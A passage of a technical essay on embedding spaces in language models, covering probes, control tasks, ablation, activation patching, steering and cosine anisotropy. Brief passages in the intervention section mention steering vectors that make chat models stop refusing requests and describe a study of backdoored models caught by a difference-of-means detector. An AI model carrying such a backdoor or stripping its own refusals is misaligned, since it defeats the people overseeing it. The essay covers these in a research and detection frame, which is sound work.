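# Semantic clustering, vector arithmetic and context in the embedding spaces of large language models: what the evidence supports

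## What an embedding space is, and the three claims made about it

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a language model uses to represent a piece of text. Just as a vector of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, a vector of 768 numbers marks a point in a 768-dimensional space, where distances and angles can also be measured. An embedding space is the set of all vectors a model could assign at a given stage of its computation.

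Textbooks and research papers often make three claims about these spaces. The first is that related concepts lie near each other. The second is that adding and subtracting vectors captures relations between words, as in the stock example king − man + woman ≈ queen. The third is that attention, the part of the model that brings in the surrounding text, uses context to select which regions of the space are active. Whether each claim holds depends a good deal on which vectors are meant.

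### One sentence through a transformer

The steps below show how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes the sentence "I went to the river bank". They describe the decoder-only kind, which produces text one token at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual procedure, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary from frequent chunks of text. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, of which 30 to 40% are parts of words. Common words are usually single tokens.

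Each token has an ID number that corresponds to one row of a large table, the input table. That row is the token's static embedding, and it is the same in every sentence. The input table of RoBERTa-base, a model from 2019, has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers each (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025, *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*). These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model's parameters. Some models, including RoBERTa, also add a vector for the token's position in the text to its static embedding.

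From here on every token position carries a running sum, the residual stream. The term comes from the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer computes two things from the current sum and adds both back in:

$$x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

Here $x_i^{\,l}$ is the hidden state of the token at position $i$ after layer $l$. The sum starts with the static embedding, which stays in it unless some layer adds a vector that cancels it.

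The attention output is itself a sum over attention heads, and each head works like this:

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\; x_j W_V W_O$$

Suppose position $i$ holds "bank". The head multiplies the hidden state at that position by the query matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the hidden state at every position up to and including "bank" by the key matrix $W_K$ to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's width $d_h$ (often 64 or 128), gives one score per position. The softmax function raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, giving positive weights that add up to 1. With invented scores of 3 for "river", 1 for "bank" and 0 for each of the other four words, the weights are about 0.75, 0.10 and 0.04 respectively.

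The head then multiplies each position's hidden state by the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$, and adds the results in those proportions. In this example, the update to "bank" therefore consists mostly of transformed information from "river". Elhage and colleagues stress that two parts of this process are separable. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head draws from, and the combined value-output matrix $W_V W_O$ determines what it copies from them. In "I deposited money at the bank", "bank" starts from the same static embedding, but its heads can draw on "money" and "deposited". In "the bank of the river", a decoder-only model cannot add anything from "river" to "bank", because the sum excludes later positions. Encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa do not have this restriction.

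The feed-forward layer moves nothing between positions. It takes one position's vector $x$ and computes $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$. Each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ acts as a detector for some pattern in the vector, the non-linear function $g$ turns the match into an activation, and each activation decides how much of the corresponding row of $W_{\text{out}}$ goes into the stream. There are typically four times as many detectors as the stream has dimensions. (Before each of these steps the model also rescales the vector, which matters little for what follows.)

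After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state at the final position with each vocabulary token's output vector, which is stored in a second table. These dot products are the tokens' scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, each score is also a sum, apart from the rescaling, of contributions from the static embedding, every head and every feed-forward layer. Ferrando and colleagues use this decomposition to measure how much a single component contributes to a prediction.

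### Four spaces under one name

Writers use "the embedding space" for at least four things. Elhage and colleagues note that people often call the residual stream vectors "the embedding", but avoid the word themselves, partly because a position's stream can also store information about other tokens. The philosophical paper *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the term to the possible activity of any layer. Other authors mean the input table or a separate piece of software.

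| Space | One vector for each | Depends on surrounding text? | What training shapes it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input table | token in the vocabulary | No | feeding the first layer |
| Hidden states of a given layer | token position in a particular text | Yes | later layers, and in the end the next token |
| Output vectors | token in the vocabulary | No | scoring the next token |
| Sentence-embedding model | sentence or passage | The vector covers the whole text | placing similar texts close together |

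It would be convenient if these were four views of one geometry. They aren't, at least in the cases researchers have checked.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which multiplies a token's static embedding directly by the output vectors. At best, such a model can reproduce how often one token follows another. The static embedding of "Barack" must then match the output vector of "Obama", but it need not match the output vector of "Barack". In a full model, this direct path remains as one term among many.

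Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared the input and output tables in a version of OLMo-1B, an open model, that keeps them separate. The average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) between a token's input vector and its output vector was 0.012. It rose to 0.440 after the best rotation of one table onto the other, and to 0.574 after the best linear map. Fitting alone raises the similarity somewhat, so the last two figures probably overstate how alike the tables are. Results for Pythia-2.8B, another open model, were similar, at −0.001, 0.456 and 0.518.

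Many models use one table for both input and output, a practice called weight tying that goes back to *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016). GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma all do so. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), so does Llama 3.2, whereas DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 keep the tables separate. Lopardo and colleagues aligned the table of a tied OLMo-1B with both tables of the untied version, and found it more similar to the output vectors (0.719) than to the input vectors (0.525). Patterns that older studies found in RoBERTa's table may therefore come more from its use in predicting tokens than from its use in supplying word meanings to the first layer, and they may be weaker in the input table of a large untied model.

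Hidden states also differ from layer to layer. In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) passed the texts of 30 benchmark tasks through 31 models, made one vector per text at each layer, and measured how far each text's nearest neighbours stayed the same from one layer to the next. Their score is the number of neighbours shared by the two layers divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both. In the six base language models, it averaged 0.121 higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third, so neighbourhoods changed less in the later layers. In 13 encoder-based embedding models, the difference was only 0.015. The last layer isn't reliably the best one to use, either. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), some intermediate layer outperformed the final one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average.

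A plausible reason is that training pushes the final hidden state toward whatever predicts the next token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a CEO saying that a deal was "done" and a surgeon saying the same of a procedure. Just before "done", the same few words are likely to come next in both sentences, so their hidden states may lie close together even though one sentence is about a merger and the other about a patient. This is an argument from an example, but it fits the weaker results people get when they use a language model's hidden states as sentence vectors without further training. In *Following the Autoregressive Nature of LLM Embeddings via Compression and Alignment* (2025), such a baseline scored 20% lower on average on ten sentence-similarity tests than the version trained for the purpose.

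Developers give sentence-embedding models that further training by tuning a transformer on texts with known similarity until similar texts have nearby embeddings. Because the training aims for this nearness, finding it in such a model is weak evidence about a chatbot's internal representations. A result from any of the four spaces needs to be tested again in another before it can be assumed to hold there.

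### Why similar use should give similar vectors

The idea that meaning shows up as geometry is older than neural language models. The linguists Zellig Harris (1954) and J. R. Firth (1957) proposed that one can infer a word's meaning from the words around it. In Firth's words, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". If "cat" and "dog" both appear near "fed", "vet" and "fur", a method that builds vectors from contexts will give them similar vectors.

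Two systems, word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), put this into practice. word2vec learns its vectors by predicting a word's neighbours from the word, or the word from its neighbours, over millions of sentences. GloVe counts how often each pair of words occurs together in the whole corpus, then fits vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the counts. Both give each word one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a business that lends money.

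Large language models are trained to predict the next token from its context, so the distributional idea applies to them too, and for the output vectors it can almost be proved. Suppose a model gives two tokens the same probability after every possible text. Their scores are then always equal. The difference between the scores is the dot product of the final hidden state with the difference between the two output vectors, so this product is zero for every hidden state the model can produce. If those hidden states span the whole space, the two output vectors must be identical.

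No such argument applies to the input table, because later layers can treat two tokens alike even when their static embeddings are far apart. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) points out that random vectors in so many dimensions start out nearly at right angles to each other, and finds that in many models training leaves most pairs that way. Training adds a small set of unusually similar pairs, many of which are only variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". The distributional idea also predicts similarity of *use* rather than of meaning, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in much the same contexts.

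### The three claims, weak and strong

The weak form of the nearness claim is that, in a specified embedding space, pairs of related items have more similar vectors on average than pairs of unrelated items. The strong form is that distance measures meaning in any embedding space, so the closer any two vectors are, the closer the concepts they represent.

*RDP LoRA* (Çelebi, Asker and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing which layers of a model to fine-tune, states the strong form as settled fact: "semantic similarity is explicitly encoded as geometric distance within the embedding space". It supports this by citing earlier work and showing a three-dimensional picture of word groups such as animals and musical terms. Its method builds on this claim by treating distances between hidden states at successive layers as changes of meaning, but those hidden states belong to different spaces from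 the one in the picture.

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, also take nearness as a premise, but they name the space (sentence embeddings) and test the premise on their own material. They had 125 people write short definitions of concepts, and the vectors separated the definitions by concept even with the target word removed. When they used the vectors to predict which things a given person would count under a concept, accuracy was 0.630, which is better than guessing (0.500) but well below the limit set by people's own consistency (0.893). Even the weak form of the claim can need some preparation of the data. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) found that hidden states of sentences with the same meaning were closer to each other than to those of other sentences, but this became visible only after removing a few dominant directions that mostly encode features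 such as the text's language.

The arithmetic claim concerns offsets, the differences between two vectors. In its weak form, word pairs that share a relation have offsets pointing in roughly similar directions, more so than randomly matched pairs. In its strong form, the offset is the same for every pair that shares a relation, whatever the relation, so B − A + C is nearest to the word that completes "A is to B as C is to what?" When Guha computed king − man + woman in a decoder model's input table, "queen" was among the 40 most similar tokens but not the first, even after he excluded tokens containing "king", "woman" or "women". This one example gives some support to the weak form but contradicts the strong form.

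Selection by context is the hardest of the three claims to define precisely. The weak form is that a token's hidden state shifts systematically with the surrounding text, so that "bank" has a different hidden state near "river" than near "money". The strong form is that the meanings are already laid out in regions of the space, and that attention activates the region that fits and leaves the others inactive. The formula above does not establish the strong form. It assigns weights to positions in the text and has no term for regions of the space, and each head then adds a vector to a sum. Selection might still be a fair description of the outcome, but that requires separate evidence.

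The strong form also assumes that the static embedding holds enough semantic information for context to select from. Grindrod and Grindrod describe an alternative, which they call "meaning eliminativism" after a position in the philosophy of language. On this view, static embeddings are little more than placeholders and meaning enters during attention, so context would supply the meaning of "bank" rather than select it. However, they found a wide variety of semantic information in RoBERTa-base's static embeddings, and conclude that this rules out certain versions of the view. Selection requires such information, but its presence doesn't show that attention selects.

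### Grades of evidence

Experiments on these claims support conclusions of quite different strength, and papers often shift from one to another without saying so. The two senses of "bank" illustrate four grades of conclusion worth distinguishing.

1. A pattern exists. Hidden states of "bank" from river sentences are closer to each other than to those from money sentences, by more than a permutation null allows. To get that null, a researcher shuffles the labels "river" and "money" many times and recomputes the score each time. If 1,000 shuffles almost never match the real score, chance is a poor explanation.
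2. The information is decodable. A probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states, can tell which sense is present in sentences it has not met before. The model itself may do nothing with the difference.
3. Changing it changes the output. A researcher alters the vector while the model runs, moving it from the river side to the money side, and the predicted continuation moves from "fishing" toward "loans".
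4. The model relies on it in ordinary use. A successful change to the vector doesn't settle this, since the altered vector may be one that no real text would ever produce. Reliance takes evidence from normal running: the difference between the senses arises by itself on ordinary sentences, later layers take it up, and removing it alone damages the predictions that depend on it while leaving others as they were.

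## What a probe shows, and how to test whether the model uses it

Most evidence about the contents of hidden states comes from probes. The usual choice is a linear probe, which takes a hidden state $h$ and computes

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Training sets the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a probability for each label. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, $W$ can be a single row of numbers. That row is a direction in the embedding space, and the probe measures how far along it each hidden state lies. A multilayer probe adds one or more non-linear layers, so it can detect patterns that no single direction captures.

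High probe scores often end up supporting much larger claims, through an argument like this:

1. A probe predicts property P from a model's hidden states, on examples it did not train on.
2. So the hidden states contain information about P.
3. So the model represents P.
4. So the model uses P when it produces text.

Only the first line is a measurement. The rest are inferences, and each can fail.

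### A probe for whole syntax trees

The best-known probe of the BERT period tested for syntax. In a dependency tree, each word except the root attaches to the word it depends on, and the number of links between two words is their tree distance. In "The dog near the trees barks", "dog" attaches directly to "barks", so their tree distance is 1, although three words separate them. "Trees" is right next to "barks", but their tree distance is 3 because the path between them goes through "near" and "dog".

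Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether hidden states reproduce these distances. Their probe consists of one matrix $B$, which is the same for every sentence, and it defines the distance between words $i$ and $j$ as

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

The probe takes the difference between the two hidden states, transforms it with $B$, and computes the squared length of the result. Training adjusts $B$ so that these squared lengths match the tree distances in human-annotated sentences, while the language model stays fixed. For a new sentence, the researchers computed the distance between every pair of words, joined the words into the tree with the smallest total distance, and counted how many links agreed with the human annotation.

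They tried this on BERT, on ELMo (a 2018 model built from recurrent rather than transformer layers), and on vectors that should not contain syntax trees.

| Vectors | Links recovered | Correlation with tree distances |
|---|---|---|
| None: each word simply linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's static embeddings | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Weighted averages of nearby static embeddings | 51.7% | 0.61 |
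| Untrained recurrent layer on top of the static embeddings | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The untrained layer is the most important baseline here. It is the same size as ELMo's own layer but has random weights, and it still reaches a correlation of 0.73. Without this baseline, a reader would attribute far too much of BERT's 0.86 to training. In ELMo, training the layer adds 17.2 percentage points of recovered links, which is a large effect. The comparison is less direct for BERT, because the baseline is a recurrent network and the experiment did not include an untrained BERT.

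Hewitt and Manning also limited how many dimensions $B$ could keep. Accuracy stopped improving at around 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 768 or 1,024, so a fairly small part of the space carries this information.

These results support the claim that some linear transformation makes squared distances between BERT's hidden states approximate distances in a syntax tree. They do not show that this is the only or the best way to read syntax out of the model. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with a more traditional parser that had equally few parameters. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, including English, where it scored 11.1 points higher. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) found that a particular non-linear distance made BERT's syntax more accessible still, and suggested that this is because the function roughly resembles BERT's own attention.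 A low score from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

### How much of the score belongs to the probe

A probe is itself a trained model, so it might learn the task from the labels without much help from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Take a part-of-speech probe. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective and "green" always as a preposition. The next step is to relabel the whole corpus accordingly and train the same kind of probe on the new labels. No linguistic knowledge helps with this control task, and a probe can only succeed at it by memorising which word has which label. The measure is then

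$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang report that a multilayer probe on ELMo's hidden states tagged parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy. It scored 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A probe that can memorise arbitrary labels this well could have reached much of its 97.3% by memorising. Linear probes had similar accuracy and higher selectivity. The choice of measure also affects conclusions about layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate, but probes on its second layer were much more selective.

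A hidden state usually still shows which word it came from, and a control task's random labels depend only on the word. The hidden states can therefore help a probe predict those labels, although control tasks assume that its success is entirely the probe's doing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, just 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, and so looked like the least selective method in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had pointed the opposite way. ELMo's first layer may have a similar problem. If it preserves word identity more clearly than the second, its probes would do better on the control task for that reason alone.

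In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the design of the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for unknown words, so the control task is a poor imitation of a linguistic task.

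There is also a more general objection from information theory, and it affects the step from "a probe can predict P" to "the hidden states contain P". A model computes its hidden states from the text and nothing else, so with the model fixed,

$$I(P;\, h) \le I(P;\, \text{text})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If no two texts produce the same hidden states, the two sides are equal, and the hidden states contain exactly as much information about P as the raw text does. The same holds for an untrained network that keeps different texts apart. In this strict sense "the states contain P" is true of almost any property of the text, and says next to nothing about the model. On this view it also makes little sense to prefer weak probes, since a stronger probe gives a better estimate of the information present.

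What people usually want to know is whether the information is easy to extract. Voita and Titov proposed a measure of this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Imagine that two people both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. In one version, the sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels at full cost. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels, the total is

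$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{their hidden states})$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. If the property is laid out simply in the hidden states, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total is small. A probe that has to memorise may reach the same final accuracy but pays for it along the way. Voita and Titov tested this with one of the multilayer probes that had shown low selectivity, and argue that description length does not need the careful tuning of probe settings that selectivity needs. It's still a measurement made with a particular family of probes, so one should also compute it for an untrained network.

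Controls can also target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would produce a correct answer when copied into another run. Hidden states from early in the chain succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the success labels only among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. Probes were scored by the chance that they rank a successful state above a failed one, so 0.5 is guessing. The real probes beat the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. This is much stronger evidence than a high raw score that the probes detect something related to success.

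### When a correlated property does the work

Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech with 85% accuracy and passes every check so far. It might still be relying on word identity rather than part of speech. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so a probe could score well just by distinguishing individual words. This weakens the inference from "the states contain P" to "the model represents P".

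One reply is to turn the probe around. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predict the hidden states from a list of known features, a method they call an encoding probe. They fit a linear regression with all the features, fit it again with one group left out, and see how much worse the prediction gets. Their measure is the unexplained variance:

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

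$SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total variation in the hidden states, and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the variation that the regression fails to predict. If removing part of speech but keeping the word features leaves $SS_{\text{res}}$ unchanged, part of speech adds nothing to the prediction beyond word identity.

Shen and colleagues tried this on about 180,000 tokens run through BERT. They represented word identity with static embeddings from fastText, a system in the same tradition as word2vec, and syntax with features including part of speech and depth in the syntax tree. Leaving out either set of features worsened the results, though leaving out the word features had the larger effect. They conclude that BERT's hidden states encode syntax beyond what word identity can explain.

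That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate syntax. The syntactic group also included the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. BERT adds position vectors to its static embeddings, so leaving out that group would make the predictions worse even if BERT encoded no grammar. The fastText vectors also only approximate word identity, so any lexical information they lack could show up as an effect of syntax.

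The method is more convincing when it shows that decodable information can account for very little of a layer's variation. In a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still distinguish speech sounds in the top layers with better than baseline accuracy, but removing the phonetic features hardly changed how well the encoding probe predicted those layers. The phonetic information was still present, but it made up a tiny fraction of the total variation. That fraction could still matter, since later layers can amplify a small difference. Shen and colleagues say that their probe is observational and cannot show which information the model uses in its computation.

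### Decodable but not needed for the answer

Hidden states can also hold information that the task doesn't require. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three open models that accept images and text, and asked questions like "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". One of their datasets contained 2,400 artificial scenes of three to ten simple objects, plus versions with added noise. They trained linear probes on the hidden states from which each model produced its one-word reply.

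The probes recovered nearly everything about the scene. They predicted with close to maximum accuracy whether the sphere was metal or rubber, which was not part of the question, and the colours and number of the other objects. Only the sphere's position in the image was harder to predict.

A probe can find the sphere's material, but the model probably doesn't need it to decide whether there is a blue sphere. The other objects are a weaker example of unneeded information, because checking their colours and shapes may well be part of looking for the sphere. Fedzechkina and colleagues also point out that a general-purpose model has to support unforeseen questions, so the extra information might be useful for a follow-up. Their experiment still shows that decoding a property at the moment of an answer is no evidence that the answer depended on it.

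### Four ways to intervene

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers change the model's hidden states and observe the output. For example, the model should prefer "is" to "are" after the prompt "The key", and a linear probe might be able to read off whether the subject is singular or plural.

In an ablation, the researcher removes something from the hidden state and lets the rest of the model run as usual. To ablate a single direction, given as a vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1, one subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

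$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, removing it leaves that probe unable to tell singular from plural. The researcher then checks whether the model still prefers "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. Removing any direction may do some harm, so the researcher also needs to compare the result with the effect of removing random directions.

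Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, aims to remove a property completely. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what is left until no linear probe does better than chance. The researcher then runs the model with all of these directions deleted. If its verb agreement gets much worse, and deleting equally many random directions does little harm, the model needed something in that part of the space. If its verb agreement does not get worse, the result is harder to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, note that the model may have another copy of the information or another route to the answer.

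Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the model on "The keys" and saves the hidden state of "keys" at some layer, then runs it on "The key" and replaces the state of "key" at the same layer with the saved one. If the model now assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", the saved state was enough to change the verb. A whole hidden state carries much more than grammatical number, so a narrower version swaps only the part along the probe's directions. Patching mainly tests whether a piece of information is sufficient to change the output, while ablation tests whether the model can produce the same output without it.

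Steering adds a vector to push the output in a chosen direction. A common way to get the vector is to subtract two averages:

$$u = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{plural subject}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{singular subject}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha u$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues searched over layers and token positions for the most effective difference-of-means vector, then used it to make chat models refuse requests or stop refusing them.

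The same subtraction can produce a detector without establishing causation. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined models with a hidden backdoor, which behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. They computed a difference of means from simple question-and-answer pairs, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no". Projecting hidden states onto this vector separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly, with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. This is accurate enough to serve as an alarm, but only an intervention could show whether the backdoor works through this direction.

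### When the ablated information is still there

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that ablating only the probe's own direction usually leaves the information in place, so the effect on performance doesn't show whether the model needed the property. Researchers often run this test and take a large drop in performance to mean that the model needed the property, and no drop to mean that it didn't.

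Suppose, for example, that the hidden state has two coordinates that both store the same value, $h = (y, y)$, and that the probe reads the first. Ablating the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The original probe now fails, but a new probe trained on the altered states reads $y$ equally well from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if its later layers read the first coordinate, even though $y$ is still available, and is unaffected if they read the second, even though the model depends entirely on $y$.

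Jiang tested this on small four-layer models trained on three artificial tasks: tracking whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones so far, combining rearrangements of three items, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang used five model designs, including transformers and recurrent networks, and trained each design four times on each task. After ablating one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered hidden states. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original.

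Ablating one direction lowered the models' accuracy on the bit-counting and rearrangement tasks by at most 4.9%, but only because it removed so little. Repeated removal, the procedure behind amnesic probing, deletes the full set of directions. This eliminated between 78% and 98% of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and design, while deleting equally many random directions eliminated at most 3.9%.

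The random comparison was essential on the bracket task. The procedure was still finding usable directions when it reached its limit of 100, and the hidden states had only 128 dimensions. Deleting 100 random directions from the transformer removed 59% of its accuracy above chance. The contrast was clear again at 32 directions, where deleting the probe's directions removed 83% and deleting random ones removed 4%.

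These models are tiny, and this is one author's study with four runs per condition. Jiang also fine-tuned two somewhat larger pretrained models on the bit-counting task, the transformer Pythia-160M and the recurrent Mamba-130M. Deleting 256 directions reduced their accuracy above chance by 71% and 89% respectively, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. But the results varied widely between runs, and in most conditions with pretrained models, some information was still decodable when the procedure reached its limit. The results also concern only linear probes. In one small Mamba run, a new probe did no better than chance while the model still solved the task, so the model may have stored the answer in a non-linear form. The exact numbers may not carry over to large language models, but the logic of the toy example does. Researchers can address the problem by training one more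 probe after the ablation, which takes little compute.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, on questions that take a falsehood for granted. Their linear probe for false premises reached 77% accuracy at its best layer. Ablating the probe's direction restored the correct answer in 0 of 25 cases where the model had gone along with the falsehood, while ablating a direction tied to the false word itself restored it in 11 of 25. They conclude that a property can be linearly decodable without causally controlling what the model generates.

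The general conclusion is right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. It used only 25 cases, and 18 of them phrased the falsehood in the same way. Davide and Collovà applied the ablation in layers 19 to 29, where probes detected falsehood with only about 61% accuracy, although probes worked best at layer 10. They don't report training a new probe after the ablation, so the information may have survived it. It also isn't clear why deleting a signal for "this premise is false" should help the model give the right answer. If the model used that signal to correct the premise, deleting it should make the answers worse.

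Choosing which layer to intervene on is also difficult. Researchers often pick the one with the best probe score, but in Jiang's pretrained models, ablation never did the most damage there. For Pythia-160M on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate (98.8%) at the last layer, but ablating a single direction did the most damage four layers earlier, where it lowered performance by about 30 percentage points.

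### Edits that change too much

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, judge an edit by whether it is complete, meaning that it changes the target property, and selective, meaning that it leaves unrelated properties unchanged. An edit that turns "is" into "are" by scrambling half the sentence would be complete but not selective.

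They also warn that a probe's boundary between singular and plural need not match the distinction the model draws. Their alternative uses no probe and moves the hidden state in the direction that most increases the score of "are" relative to "is". It beat earlier methods on their combined measure of completeness and selectivity, in tests on Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M. That is a real advantage for controlling the output, but a change in output is weak evidence about representation when the researcher has chosen the edit to produce that change. This is easiest to see at the last layer, where the direction is just the output vector of "are" minus the output vector of "is". Adding it raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by simple algebra, whether or not the model represents grammatical number.

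Steering with a large $\alpha$ can also push the hidden state far outside the range that later layers received in training. Even a patched state taken from real text can cause problems in an unfamiliar context. Patchscopes, for example, inserts a hidden state into a different prompt so that the model can describe its contents in words. Barez and colleagues warn that this can produce activations unlike those of normal operation, and that the description may lose or distort some of the information. Makelov and colleagues, in a 2024 finding cited by Jiang, showed that a patch can change the output as if it had changed a feature while actually working through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. Such a patch controls the output without showing how the model ordinarily produces it.

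The most ambitious use of interventions is to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher looks for a mapping between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the hidden states. According to Barez and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues found in 2025 that a complex enough mapping can match an arbitrary network to the desired algorithm, even if the network has random weights. As with a multilayer probe, the mapping can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, even though this test also requires the network and the algorithm to agree under intervention.

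Some of the same precautions help here, such as running the test on an untrained copy of the network and checking the mapping on many new inputs. Restricting the mapping to linear functions helps more, because a linear mapping can do much less of the computation itself. However, this restriction also assumes that the network stores the algorithm's variables as directions, so a network that carries out the algorithm but stores them in some other form would fail the test.

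## How closeness is measured, and how the measure misleads

The claim that related concepts lie near each other needs a number for how near two vectors are. Researchers mostly use one of two. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, while cosine similarity compares only their directions:

$$d(u,v)=\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2}, \qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

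Here $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can give different nearest neighbours when vectors differ in length. Let $u=(1,2)$, $v=(2,4)$ and $w=(2,1)$. The vectors $u$ and $v$ point the same way, so their cosine is 1, but they are $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ apart. The cosine of $u$ and $w$ is $(2+2)/(\sqrt5\cdot\sqrt5)=0.8$, and they are $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart. The nearest neighbour of $u$ is therefore $v$ by cosine and $w$ by Euclidean distance. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2(1-\cos)$ (Bouhsine, 2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*), so both measures rank neighbours identically.

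### Why unrelated words can have a cosine of 0.99

Whether a cosine of 0.9 is high depends on the typical cosine between unrelated words. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, give the example of a space where random words average 0.95. In that space, a pair at 0.9 is less alike than the average random pair. The average cosine over random pairs is the usual measure of anisotropy, and it would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions.

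Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine similarity between randomly paired words at each layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, using 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences. Every layer above the input was anisotropic, meaning that its vectors were unevenly spread across directions. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbed to almost 1 in layer 12. To correct for this, Ethayarajh subtracted each layer's random-pair average from the similarities measured there.

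Subtracting a baseline doesn't explain where the shared similarity comes from. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found out by splitting the cosine into one term per dimension:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

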